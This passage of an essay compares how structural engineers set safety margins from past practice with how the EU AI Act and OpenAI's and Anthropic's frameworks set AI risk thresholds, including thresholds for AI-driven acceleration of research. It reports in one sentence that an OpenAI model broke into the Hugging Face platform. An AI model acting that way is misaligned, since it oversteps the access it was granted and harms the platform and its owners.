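|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at the site | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Response to gusts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 |

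A better model removes the code's conservative bias, which makes structures weaker on average, but it also reduces the uncertainty, so fewer structures end up much too weak for their site. For wind speed, these effects almost cancel. Designs become 20 percent weaker, but the failure probability rises by only 8 percent. The code's value for the response to gusts has no such bias, so a better model makes structures safer.

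Replacing all four parts makes designs 38 percent weaker and about four times as likely to fail. An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load would restore the original failure probability, and designs would still need 30 percent less strength than before.

These results depend on estimates of how conservative the code is. Teichgräber checked the wind speed estimate of 0.8 against records from 265 German weather stations, which gave 0.82, but found no data to check the estimate for terrain and height, where a better model reduces safety the most.

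### How strength and errors can offset each other

Uncounted strength makes the calculated failure rate too high, while uncounted errors make it too low. Very different combinations of the two can therefore produce a ratio of calculated to observed failures near 2. The ratio would be 2, for example, if engineers calculated 20 failures a year per million structures and 10 occurred.

| Failures per million structures per year | Much hidden strength, many errors | Little hidden strength, no errors |
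|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 20 | 20 |
| Real failures without a gross error | 1 | 10 |
| Real failures with a gross error | 9 | 0 |
| All real failures | 10 | 10 |

Errors cause 90 percent of failures in the first case, as several of the failure surveys suggest, and none in the second. Proske's ratio is 2 in both cases, so it cannot show how important errors are.

The difference matters when engineers want to use the hidden strength. If a more exact design method removed all of it, failures without a gross error would rise to 20 in both cases. Total failures would double in the second case but almost triple in the first, from 10 to 29. That total could rise further, because some of the lost strength had been absorbing errors.

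Proske suggests that engineers may count on implicit safety when they assess existing structures. They have an incentive to do so, because strengthening an old bridge is expensive and a better model often shows that the bridge already meets the requirements. Teichgräber's analysis is a reason for caution. If engineers check old structures with a less conservative model but leave the partial factors unchanged, they will accept weaker structures than before, and the average failure probability of the accepted structures may rise.

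### Whether the comparison is valid

Comparing calculated and observed failure rates is common in other fields, but structural engineers often reject it, as Proske and Schmid acknowledge. One objection is that the two rates cover different events, since a member can exceed a limit state in a calculation without any collapse occurring. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) similarly criticizes the usual reliability measures for treating slight local yielding the same as complete collapse if both exceed the same limit state.

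Proske accepts the distinction and notes that for some bridges the probabilities of local failure and collapse differ by more than a factor of ten. A factor of that size would reverse the result. If only one in ten calculated failures led to a collapse, the bridge calculations would imply 2 collapses per 100,000 bridges a year. The observed figure is almost 12, so bridges would be collapsing about six times as often as calculated, as Spaethe expected. But a bridge has many members that can fail, and a calculation for one of them leaves out the rest. We can't tell which correction is larger without knowing how each published calculation dealt with this.

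Published calculations may also be an unrepresentative sample of real structures. Proske and Schmid say that the 21 publications in their set do not represent the building stock. Engineers have more reason to publish an analysis of a tall tower, a building in an earthquake zone or an old structure in doubtful condition than one of an ordinary house. The highest probability in the set, about 0.2, comes from a study of existing concrete structures. If such cases are overrepresented, the calculated median is too high, and part of the apparent implicit safety comes from how researchers choose their subjects.

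Proske replies that a calculation can be worth comparing with reality even if it leaves out some factors, as long as the comparison accounts for the most important ones. The 2018 paper also notes that the Eurocode lets its writers choose design values either from experience or from failure probabilities. If these methods are equivalent, Proske argues, the probabilities must have some connection with reality.

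The designs are connected with experience, but this second argument doesn't show that the probabilities are. The two methods are equivalent because code writers calibrate them to give similar designs, which they can do with quite different probabilities.

Proske also suggests that the many factors missing from the calculation, some of which raise the failure rate and some of which lower it, may follow a normal distribution with a mean near zero. The central limit theorem could explain why the sum of many independent factors is roughly normal, but not why its mean would be near zero. Engineers would need to measure the sizes of the factors to find out whether they cancel out.

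The case for using collapse data only to find large errors is stronger, because even a rough count can reveal them. If buildings had a calculated failure probability of one in a billion a year and one in a thousand collapsed each year, differences in definitions could not explain the gap. A comparison that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more can still detect an error of a factor of a million, but it cannot confirm that a calculation is right to within a factor of two.

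### Why other sources find more collapses than calculated

Some engineers report the opposite of Proske's result. In *Human Error Analysis*, lecture notes based on a textbook by Nowak and Collins (2000), Górski and Skowronek put the calculated failure probabilities of buildings and bridges between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. They say observed rates may be ten times higher, mainly because the calculations leave out human error. For American bridges they give an observed rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 10 to 100,000 times the calculated values.

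Proske's median for bridges, 1.17 × 10⁻⁴, is in the middle of that observed range, so the two sides largely agree about how often bridges collapse. But the calculated probability in Proske's table is at least 200 times higher than the other side's.

The lower figures are close to the targets that codes set for new structures. EN 1990's annual target for ordinary buildings is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and Proske gives 10⁻⁶ as the usual target. Proske's table instead uses published calculations for particular structures, many of which fall far short of the target. For bridges, using the targets instead of the published calculations reverses the answer.

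| Calculated figure | Collapses counted | Observed divided by calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Published calculations, 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ | All | 0.6 |
| Usual target for new structures, 10⁻⁶ | All | 117 |
| Usual target for new structures, 10⁻⁶ | Overload only, if this causes a tenth of collapses | 12 |

The second row is the better test of whether a code's target predicts failures, and it shows that the target predicts them badly. Human error is one possible reason. Another is floods, which the ordinary calculation does not cover and which are the leading cause of bridge collapses in Proske's sources. Many of the bridges are also old, and their designers followed earlier rules.

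The third row removes most of these events. Proske made a similar adjustment in 2018, using a share of one tenth for three of the sources, and found that three of the observed rates, two of them for European bridges, were then close to 10⁻⁶. This is the fairest comparison with the target because both sides cover much the same loads, but it relies on only a few collapses and an assumed share.

Proske tried another way to reconcile the target with the full count. Because structures deteriorate, Proske replaced the constant target with one from the Swiss standard SIA 269 that starts at 10⁻⁶ and rises with age. At an assumed average bridge age of about fifty years, this target was high enough to cover nearly all the observed rates since 1950. Proske then raised it by about 30 percent to allow for human error and interactions between different kinds of failure, and it covered one more observed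 rate.

Proske's 30 percent correction for errors is hard to reconcile with the failure surveys. If errors caused 90 percent of collapses, the correction would have to be a factor of ten. The small correction fits the view that floods, not errors, cause most bridge collapses today. But the agreement between calculated and observed probabilities then already assumes this view, so it cannot be evidence for it.

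Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, says that further factors could improve the match between probabilities and frequencies. They could, but once an analyst adjusts a calculation to fit the record, that record no longer tests it. Proske acknowledges in the *Conclusion* (2018) of a book on the same comparison that two factors can easily make one figure fit another, but says that major efforts went into justifying each value. A better test would be to fix the factors using one country's bridges and then predict the collapses in another.

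### Using collapse frequencies directly

The dispute has not been settled. Proske and Teichgräber both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Vrouwenvelder and colleagues on the interpretation of probability, which still discusses how closely calculations can be expected to match observed failures.

Proske has begun to assess bridges without calculated probabilities. In *Risk assessment of all Swiss railway and highway bridges*, Proske and Standtke (2025) assessed about 14,000 bridges using collapse frequencies. They adjusted the frequency for each bridge with factors based on collapse databases and earlier studies, partly with the help of AI. They then combined it with the consequences of a collapse, such as detour length and possible loss of life.

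This approach can detect effects that the usual calculation misses. For example, concrete bridges collapse much less often than steel or timber ones. *KI/ML-based Analysis and Interpretation of the IABSE-Bridge Collapse Database*, a study of records kept by an international association of bridge engineers, proposes to test whether their weight is the reason, since a heavy bridge is harder for a flood to move. A calculation for traffic treats that weight only as an extra load.

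Collapse frequencies include the effects of errors, hidden strength and floods without anyone having to model them. But they describe past bridges, and collapses are so rare that checking predictions against them is slow. The Swiss rate in Proske's 2018 data is around 1 in 100,000 per bridge per year. At that rate, 14,000 bridges would have one collapse about every seven years, so it would take many decades to find out whether Proske and Standtke had ranked them correctly.

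## When past practice is a sound standard

A code committee that takes its target from existing buildings doesn't need to know how often buildings really collapse. It relies on a simpler argument: people have lived with these structures for decades and are satisfied with them, so new structures with the same calculated reliability should be acceptable too. The argument has four premises:

- Engineers have built many structures of this kind, and people have used them for a long time.
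- When one of them failed, people found out.
- Society knew this record and accepted it.
- Engineers and builders will use the new rules under the same conditions as the old ones.

If all four are true, acceptance of past practice covers everything that affects collapses, including gross errors and implicit safety, whether or not anyone can model them. In the illustrative example with one faulty building in a thousand, the calculated failure rate was one in a million a year and the real rate was eleven in a million. If people were content with the real rate, and new buildings have the same calculated rate and are as prone to errors as the old ones, people should be content with the new ones too. A committee can therefore copy the calculated figure without knowing the real one.

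### Why the conditions matter most

When a record is short or patchy, engineers can often improve it by waiting longer, pooling data between countries or counting more carefully. New York State keeps a database of bridge failures across the United States, and New York's own bridges appear in it unusually often. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* and the researchers who analysed the database both say this is probably because New York was more diligent about reporting. Publicity is uneven too. Proske notes that collapses under traffic get more attention than collapses in floods, because they tend to kill more people. The public may therefore have "accepted" the flood risk partly because it didn't notice it.

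If new structures differ from old ones in loads, size, workmanship or maintenance, the record of the old ones cannot establish how safe the new ones are, however large and complete it is. These conditions can differ even when the rules are the same. Italian road bridges have a markedly different collapse frequency under traffic from bridges in other European countries, and Proske attributes this to poor maintenance rather than to different standards.

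In the history written for NIST, Ellingwood states the same condition explicitly, calling judgement a good way to set safety factors while a technology "is stable or evolves slowly" and the people who write standards can learn from experience. The long-term figures for bridges are consistent with this. Proske extrapolates that the collapse frequency of bridges falls almost fivefold per century, although better maintenance probably explains part of the decline.

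Ellingwood thought that by 2000 new technologies, faster changes in construction and higher public expectations had made this trial and error hard to defend, and recommended probabilistic methods instead. These methods help a committee extend a margin to a new material or mix of loads. But Ellingwood lists assessing historically acceptable designs as one way to choose the target, and a committee that does this still depends on the old record to justify the level of safety.

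### How long a record has to be

Suppose that structures fail independently at a rate of p a year, and that engineers have watched them for N structure-years, where one structure-year is one structure in service for one year. The chance that they have seen no failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If structures fail independently at an annual rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in N structure-years is e^(−pN), which is about 5 percent when pN is 3. If p were higher than 3/N, the chance of at least one failure would have been above 95 percent. So after N structure-years without a failure, 3/N is the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate.

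To support a rate of one in a million, engineers therefore need about three million structure-years without a failure, such as 60,000 buildings over fifty years. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. Proske's estimates of how many structures exist worldwide show which types are numerous enough to provide such a record.

| Type of structure | Number worldwide | Failure-free time needed to support one in a million a year |
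|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 billion | 13 hours |
| Bridges | 5.25 million | 7 months |
| Dams | 950,000 | 3 years |
| Wind turbines | 450,000 | 7 years |
| Tunnels | 125,000 | 24 years |
| Stadiums | 5,000 | 600 years |
| Nuclear power plants | 600 | 5,000 years |

Some buildings and bridges collapse in any span of several decades, and there are so many of these structures that engineers can estimate the actual rate and ask whether people tolerate it. There are far fewer stadiums and nuclear plants, so several decades without a failure is compatible with a failure rate far above one in a million.

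A committee that only wants to keep an accepted level of safety may not need a failure rate as low as one in a million. The record has to be long enough to support the rate people will tolerate. If they would tolerate one collapse a year per 100,000 structures, 300,000 structure-years without a failure would be enough.

The bound also assumes that failures are independent, but failures of bridges on the same river are not. Suppose that 1,000 bridges in one valley have stood for thirty years without a collapse. For those 30,000 bridge-years, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year. Now suppose that a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year would destroy a hundred of the bridges. The average failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper bound. Yet the chance of thirty years without such a flood is 74 percent, so engineers in this valley would probably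 have a clean record and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flood at least once, engineers would need about 300 years of observations, or records from many valleys that flood independently. Building more bridges in the same valley would not raise that chance. The bridge failure database that New York keeps shows almost twice as many failures in 1993 as in any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded. A survey that ended in 1992 would have made bridges look much safer.

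When structures age, early structure-years also cannot substitute for later ones. Watching 300,000 bridges for their first ten years gives three million bridge-years, but no information about corrosion or metal fatigue in year forty. The American bridges at Point Pleasant and over the Mianus River, both among UNC Charlotte's *Bridge failure cases*, collapsed after decades of apparently good service.

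### What a good record can hide

Engineers who look only at collapses will never find wasted strength, because a structure twice as strong as it needs to be and one that is only just strong enough both stand up. A committee that calibrates to past practice will therefore carry that waste into the new code. This is how brick walls could keep reliability indices above 7 while some steel members had 1.5.

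For the same reason, it is hard to notice when a margin has become too small. Suppose that 100,000 buildings have a failure rate of one in a million a year, or one collapse every ten years on average. A revision of the code makes new buildings a little more slender, and the rate for the next 100,000 triples, so the committee should expect three collapses among them in ten years. But there is a 20 percent chance that it will see one or none and conclude that the revision was harmless. Ellingwood reports that safety factors have generally declined over the past century, and each reduction that caused no apparent harm could have been used to justify the next.

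Conservative codes also make it hard to tell from buildings that stand whether the theory behind the codes is right. *The vicious circle of corroboration or pseudo-confirmation in science and engineering*, a 2023 essay, argues that a test strongly supports a theory only if the predicted outcome would be unlikely without the theory. Codes keep the failure of any one part so rare that a building will almost certainly stand even if the engineer's theory is rather poor, which makes its survival weak evidence for the theory.

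Removing a margin that looks excessive can do harm even when the calculation behind the change is correct. In the earlier beam example, halving the scatter in strength to 5 percent let engineers reduce the mean resistance from 200 to 177 without changing β. But suppose one beam in a hundred contains a mistake that reduces its strength by a quarter.

| | Old beam | Slimmer beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance without a mistake | 200 | 177 |
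| Failure probability without a mistake | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Failure probability with a mistake | 2.3 in 100 | 6.0 in 100 |
| Failure probability, all beams together | 4.3 in 10,000 | 8.0 in 10,000 |

The total failure probability almost doubles, although β has not changed. The material the engineers saved had been protecting the faulty beams, and they had no reason to notice this because their calculation left those beams out.

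### Bridges that outran their record

After 1830, by Proske's account, French engineers built more than 200 wire suspension bridges within a few years, partly because these bridges could span greater distances than conventional ones. Even if all 200 had stood for ten years without an accident, those 2,000 bridge-years would have supported only the claim that the accident rate was below 1.5 in 1,000 a year. Archives de Maine-et-Loire's *La construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine* reports that the bridges were very light and that several had accidents.

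The Basse-Chaîne suspension bridge in Angers, with a span of 102 metres, opened in 1839. On 16 April 1850 a column of soldiers crossed it in a strong wind. They had broken step on their commander's orders, but the wind set the bridge swaying and the soldiers made it worse as they tried to keep their balance. The bridge collapsed and 226 of them died. The engineering database Structurae lists overloading and rusted cables as the causes. Eleven years of service had not tested the bridge against a crowd, a gale and corroded wire together. Bridgemeister's *1839 Basse-Chaîne (Angers)* records that French engineers almost stopped building suspension bridges afterwards.

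The best-known study of such cases is *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), by the British engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker. From 143 accidents, they picked a series of famous bridge failures in which engineers had extended an established type of design: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. Brady summarises their explanation in *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013). The designers had generally provided the strength that accepted practice required. The bridges failed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", an effect that hardly mattered in small bridges of the type but became decisive in large ones.

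A strut shows how this can happen. Under compression, it can crush or buckle sideways. Its crushing load depends on its cross-section, while its buckling load falls with the square of its length. Suppose that a short strut crushes at a load of 100 and would buckle at 400. Designers check it only against crushing, apply a safety factor of two, and allow a load of 50. If they triple the length and keep the same cross-section, the buckling load drops to about 44, so the strut buckles before it reaches the allowed load. Designers could have used a thousand short struts without a failure and still had no warning of this, because none of those struts was ever close to buckling.

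The approval of the Dee Bridge in north-west England rested on a nearly pure argument from accepted performance. Robert Stephenson, one of the leading engineers of the day, designed the bridge with cast-iron girders and wrought-iron ties. According to the historian James Sutherland, quoted by the Duke University engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector disliked this kind of girder but approved the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed. But the Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, with spans of almost 100 feet, and Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* notes that the earlier successes had much smaller spans. The bridge fell within about a year of the inspector's approval, just after workers had added gravel to the track bed. Engineers had regarded the ties as extra security, but the ties added compression and bending to the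 girders.

At Tacoma Narrows, engineers removed a margin whose purpose they had forgotten. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed, and gave his own bridges stiff decks and additional stay cables. His bridges performed so well that later designers saw the stays as redundant. American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* describes how they left out first the stays and then the stiffening trusses. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as the George Washington Bridge's deck, and was less than half as wide relative to its length. The bridge collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. Several other slender bridges had already moved in the wind, one of them dangerously, but no bridge of this kind had collapsed before.

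Steel box girders, which are long hollow tubes welded from thin plates, spread quickly in the 1960s. In 1970, two box-girder bridges collapsed within a few months of each other. Firth's *Learning from history* recounts that four people died at the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales and 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. Stresses left over from welding and small deviations in shape had made the thin plates more likely to buckle. At West Gate, the builders also lifted each span in two halves, which left one edge of the top plate free. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* explains that this edge buckled when the half-span came off its supports because the cross-stiffeners were too weak to hold the lengthwise stiffeners in place. The lengthwise stiffeners therefore behaved like longer struts and buckled at a lower load than the designers expected. Both bridges were still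 under construction, and a good record of finished bridges is little guide to safety at that stage.

### The disputed thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker picked out failures that were 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. They suggested that thirty years is about long enough for one generation of engineers to forget why the previous one set certain limits, but they offered the interval as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation.

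Petroski went further in the early 1990s, predicting that the next major failure would come around 2000, probably in a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from a tower to the deck. Spans were growing, decks were getting thinner, and cables were vibrating in ways nobody had expected. But engineers fitted dampers, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered a catastrophic failure.

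Petroski then proposed that two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, had fulfilled the prediction instead. Both swayed so much that their owners had to close them. The designers had ignored the small sideways push of each footstep, and as the bridges moved, people fell into step to keep their balance and pushed harder. The mechanism fits Sibly and Walker's account well and resembles what happened to the soldiers in Angers, but neither footbridge collapsed. After a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that it too "might still be in the range". He later decided that it did not fit, because its designers had simply made some connecting plates too thin.

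A cycle is hard to refute if it can accommodate a different type of bridge, a swaying deck or a delay of seven years. Picking a few failures from 143 also makes it easy to find a regular interval. In October 2026, *Drama på Strömsundsbron i Sverige* (Schmidt, 2026) reported that the Strömsund Bridge in Sweden, one of the earliest cable-stayed bridges, had given way under a 100-tonne transport. This is weak support for the prediction, because a bridge from the 1950s is a poor example of designers pushing a type too far.

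The explanation is better supported than the interval, though some of the cases can be interpreted differently. Thomas Bouch, who designed the Tay Bridge, assumed a wind force that may have been barely a fifth of what struck it. The Open University argues that fatigue broke the bridge's iron fittings and that published research had already shown the danger, while *Fatigue Theory* considers the evidence for fatigue weak. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer at Quebec, allowed unusually high stresses and overruled a government engineer who objected. Both collapses seem to be at least partly cases of gross error, in which the designer ignored what others knew.

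Sibly and Walker's cases also cannot show how risky it is to extend a successful design, because all of the designs failed. Estimating that risk would require counting every type of bridge that engineers have extended beyond past experience, including those that did not fail. The count would include cable-stayed bridges in the 1990s, where engineers took the early vibrations seriously.

### Timber bridges in Norway

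Norway's recent timber bridges show that engineers working under modern codes can still build beyond what past experience covers. The Evenstad Bridge was the country's first timber road bridge in many years. *Modern Timber Bridges in Norway*, an article on its design, describes trusses of glued timber whose joints were new to bridges but familiar from hall roofs. In these joints, steel dowels pass through the timber and the steel plates inside it. A hall roof mainly carries its own weight and snow, whereas every lorry that crosses a bridge loads and unloads the joints.

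Tretten Bridge, a truss of glued timber and steel with a main span of 70 metres, opened in 2012 with a planned life of 100 years. It collapsed on 15 August 2022 with a lorry and a car on it, but nobody was seriously hurt. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority concluded in *Sub-report 1 on the bridge collapse at Tretten on 15 August 2022* (2023) that the most likely cause was block shear, in which a group of dowels tears a block of wood out of the end of a member. By current rules, the load effect on the joint was about twice what it could safely carry. Yet the load at the time of the collapse was well below the design load, so the investigators think ten years of traffic had probably weakened the timber.

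The usual safety margins had apparently made up for a check missing from the design rules, until fatigue used them up. During those ten years the bridge looked like a success. Dezeen's *Norway to inspect timber bridges after 10-year-old glulam crossing collapses* reports that inspectors examined it in 2021 and again ten weeks before it fell.

Other engineers already knew about the danger of block shear, which the Eurocodes have covered since 2004 in response to a building collapse in Finland the year before. But Tretten's designers worked during the transition to the Eurocodes and could still use the older Norwegian standard, which did not include this check. NSIA's *Sub-report 2 on the collapse of Tretten bridge on 15 August 2022* (2024) criticises everyone involved for choosing or accepting the older standard. After a similar bridge, Perkolo, fell in 2016, the Norwegian roads administration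 recalculated Tretten under the new rules and found the weak joints, but it neither strengthened the bridge nor restricted traffic.

Even a clean record for these bridges could not have justified much confidence. After the collapse, the administration closed fourteen similar bridges, according to The Construction Index. Suppose those fourteen, as well as Perkolo and Tretten, had all stood for ten years by early 2016. Those 160 bridge-years without a collapse would give an upper bound of about 1.9 percent on the annual probability of collapse. At that rate, most of the bridges would collapse within their planned 100 years.

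Wood Central's *Tretten Bridge Collapse* (2024) reports that nine of the fourteen bridges were still closed in April 2024. Proske sees the boom in timber bridges as the latest example of an old pattern, and expects more surprises from slender carbon-reinforced concrete structures and from the push to use more timber for environmental reasons.

### A changing climate

In all these cases the engineers changed the structure. The weather can also change while structures stay the same, and then even the most conventional buildings face conditions that their track record doesn't cover.

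Suppose wind is the only load on the example beam. Wind load rises with the square of wind speed, so a 5 percent increase in wind speed raises the load by about 10 percent. The beam's β falls from 3.54 to 3.0, and its failure probability rises from 2 in 10,000 to about 13 in 10,000. Calibration protects a committee against mistakes that affect old and new structures alike, but it doesn't protect against this change, because the old structures' good record comes from a period of weaker winds.

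This may already be happening on the American coasts, where tropical cyclones determine the design wind speed in much of the east. Hintermaier and Lin point out in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds* that the wind maps in the 2022 edition of the American load standard do not account for climate change. They warn that engineers may be designing many structures with unacceptably high risks.

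More than fifty specialists from fourteen countries met in Copenhagen in June 2025 and agreed on a statement, JCSS's *Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025). According to the statement, historical data were a reliable basis for design codes while the climate was stable, but present practice is "becoming insufficient". Structures built now will most likely fall short of society's expectations towards the end of their service lives, 50 to 150 years from now. The participants includedKöhler, who had defended the present system by pointing to its results, and Vrouwenvelder. The group set up a task force to prepare new guidance, an international standard and amendments to the Eurocodes within about four years.

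American researchers have been working on the same problem for NIST. *Forward-Looking Codes and Standards* (Obeysekera, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of four workshops on future hazards, loads, design criteria and adaptation. The research needs it lists include reliability methods for conditions that change over time, which would replace the assumption that next century's storms will follow the same distribution as last century's.

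Under the Copenhagen statement, future structures should meet, as far as feasible, the same performance standards as past ones, so a committee could keep its inherited target and replace only the load data. But the old load data often included a hidden safety margin, which replacing the data can remove. Suppose a national wind map overstates past winds by 10 percent. If the committee replaces it with an unbiased projection of winds 5 percent stronger than in the past, the design wind speed falls even though the real wind speed rises. To preserve the level of safety people accepted, the committee would have to calculate β for the old buildings using the winds they actually faced, then design new buildings to reach the same β in the winds they are likely to face.

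## Which AI thresholds are set by current practice and which by estimated harm

Structural engineers compare new designs with old ones partly because they have no failure rate they can trust. People who write safety rules for AI have the same problem and far less history to draw on. Their rules set thresholds for capability, computing power or risk. When a model crosses one, its developer may have to test it further, add safeguards, tighten security or stop work.

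In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, a step that also came after another of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

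A practice-based threshold is set by comparison with existing models or with what other developers do, while a harm-based threshold is set by estimating how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. Some real thresholds mix the two, and a few compare the speed of progress with that of an earlier period.

### Comparison with the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. According to a recital, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so the most capable models should count as presenting them.

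The definition contains no estimate of harm, so it would include the most advanced models even if they were harmless and exclude models well behind them even if those were already dangerous. Read literally, it also sets a threshold that rises as the best models improve. Suppose the best models score 60 on some scale this year and 80 next year. A model that scores 65 has high-impact capabilities if it comes out this year, but not if it comes out next year. The European Commission can fill some of these gaps by designating a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

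Applying the definition requires measuring how advanced a model is. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes collecting existing models' scores on a varied set of tests, then using principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce them to one or a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. A regulator could then place a new model on the same scale to see how far it is from the leading models, but the scale would not measure how dangerous those models are.

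The Act also has a simpler test. Under Article 51 (European Commission online edition, text as of July 2026), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take 29 days.

The Commission has to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But if the leading models all used a hundred times the present figure, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to rise. Neither change would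 depend on whether models had become more harmful.

Structural code committees decide what is safe enough by looking at existing buildings. Under the AI Act, comparison with existing models instead determines which new models need closer attention, so a developer whose model is similar to the leading ones has more duties.

### Models that resemble an accepted one

Under the EU's rules, companies can sign a set of detailed commitments, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

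Signatories normally have to let independent experts evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company can claim an exemption if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The comparison covers performance on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and other characteristics such as the model's architecture. Companies seldom know such details about a rival's model, so they will mostly compare a new model with one of their own.

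According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company whose model is "similarly safe or safer" also may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, gives this test its own section in a template for companies' safety frameworks, next to the section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

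Giving a new model lighter treatment because it resembles one that has already passed is the nearest equivalent in AI rules to calibrating a structural code. Nobody has to estimate afresh how much harm the new model could do, so an error in the first assessment carries over to the second model, just as an underestimated load carries over from old beams to new ones. The reliability of the comparison also depends on which characteristics are compared. Two models with the same architecture and benchmark scores can differ in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests, so the company would have to compare that too.

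### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI may not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

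These levels are based on harm, but the safeguards can change with the conduct of competitors. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they take into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A separate clause covers a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements on three conditions:

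- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause relies on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose the chance of a severe attack is 1 percent a year, and removing one of OpenAI's safeguards would raise it to 2 percent. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and the chance rises to 3 percent. Attackers can now get the same help elsewhere, so removing OpenAI's safeguard might raise the chance only to 3.1 percent. The marginal risk of removing it has dropped from 1 percentage point to 0.1, although the chance of a severe attack has tripled.

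OpenAI's conditions limit this reasoning but do not fix a level of risk. If five companies each added 0.1 points and each called its addition negligible, the chance would rise from 3 to 3.5 percent. OpenAI's safeguards also need only match the rival's, so the minimum drops whenever the rival weakens its protection further.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it to Astra in September 2026. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as models approached or reached the critical thresholds the company had imagined.

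Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tied some of its commitments to what its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

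Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore commits to following its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards because a rival has weak ones, and Anthropic would adopt stricter ones if its rivals did too. Part of each company's standard thus depends on how other companies behave, even if the danger from its own model stays the same.

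### Thresholds for the speed of progress

AI systems now help develop better AI, which could speed up progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this. Its models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research.

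Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The baselines are the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

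Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

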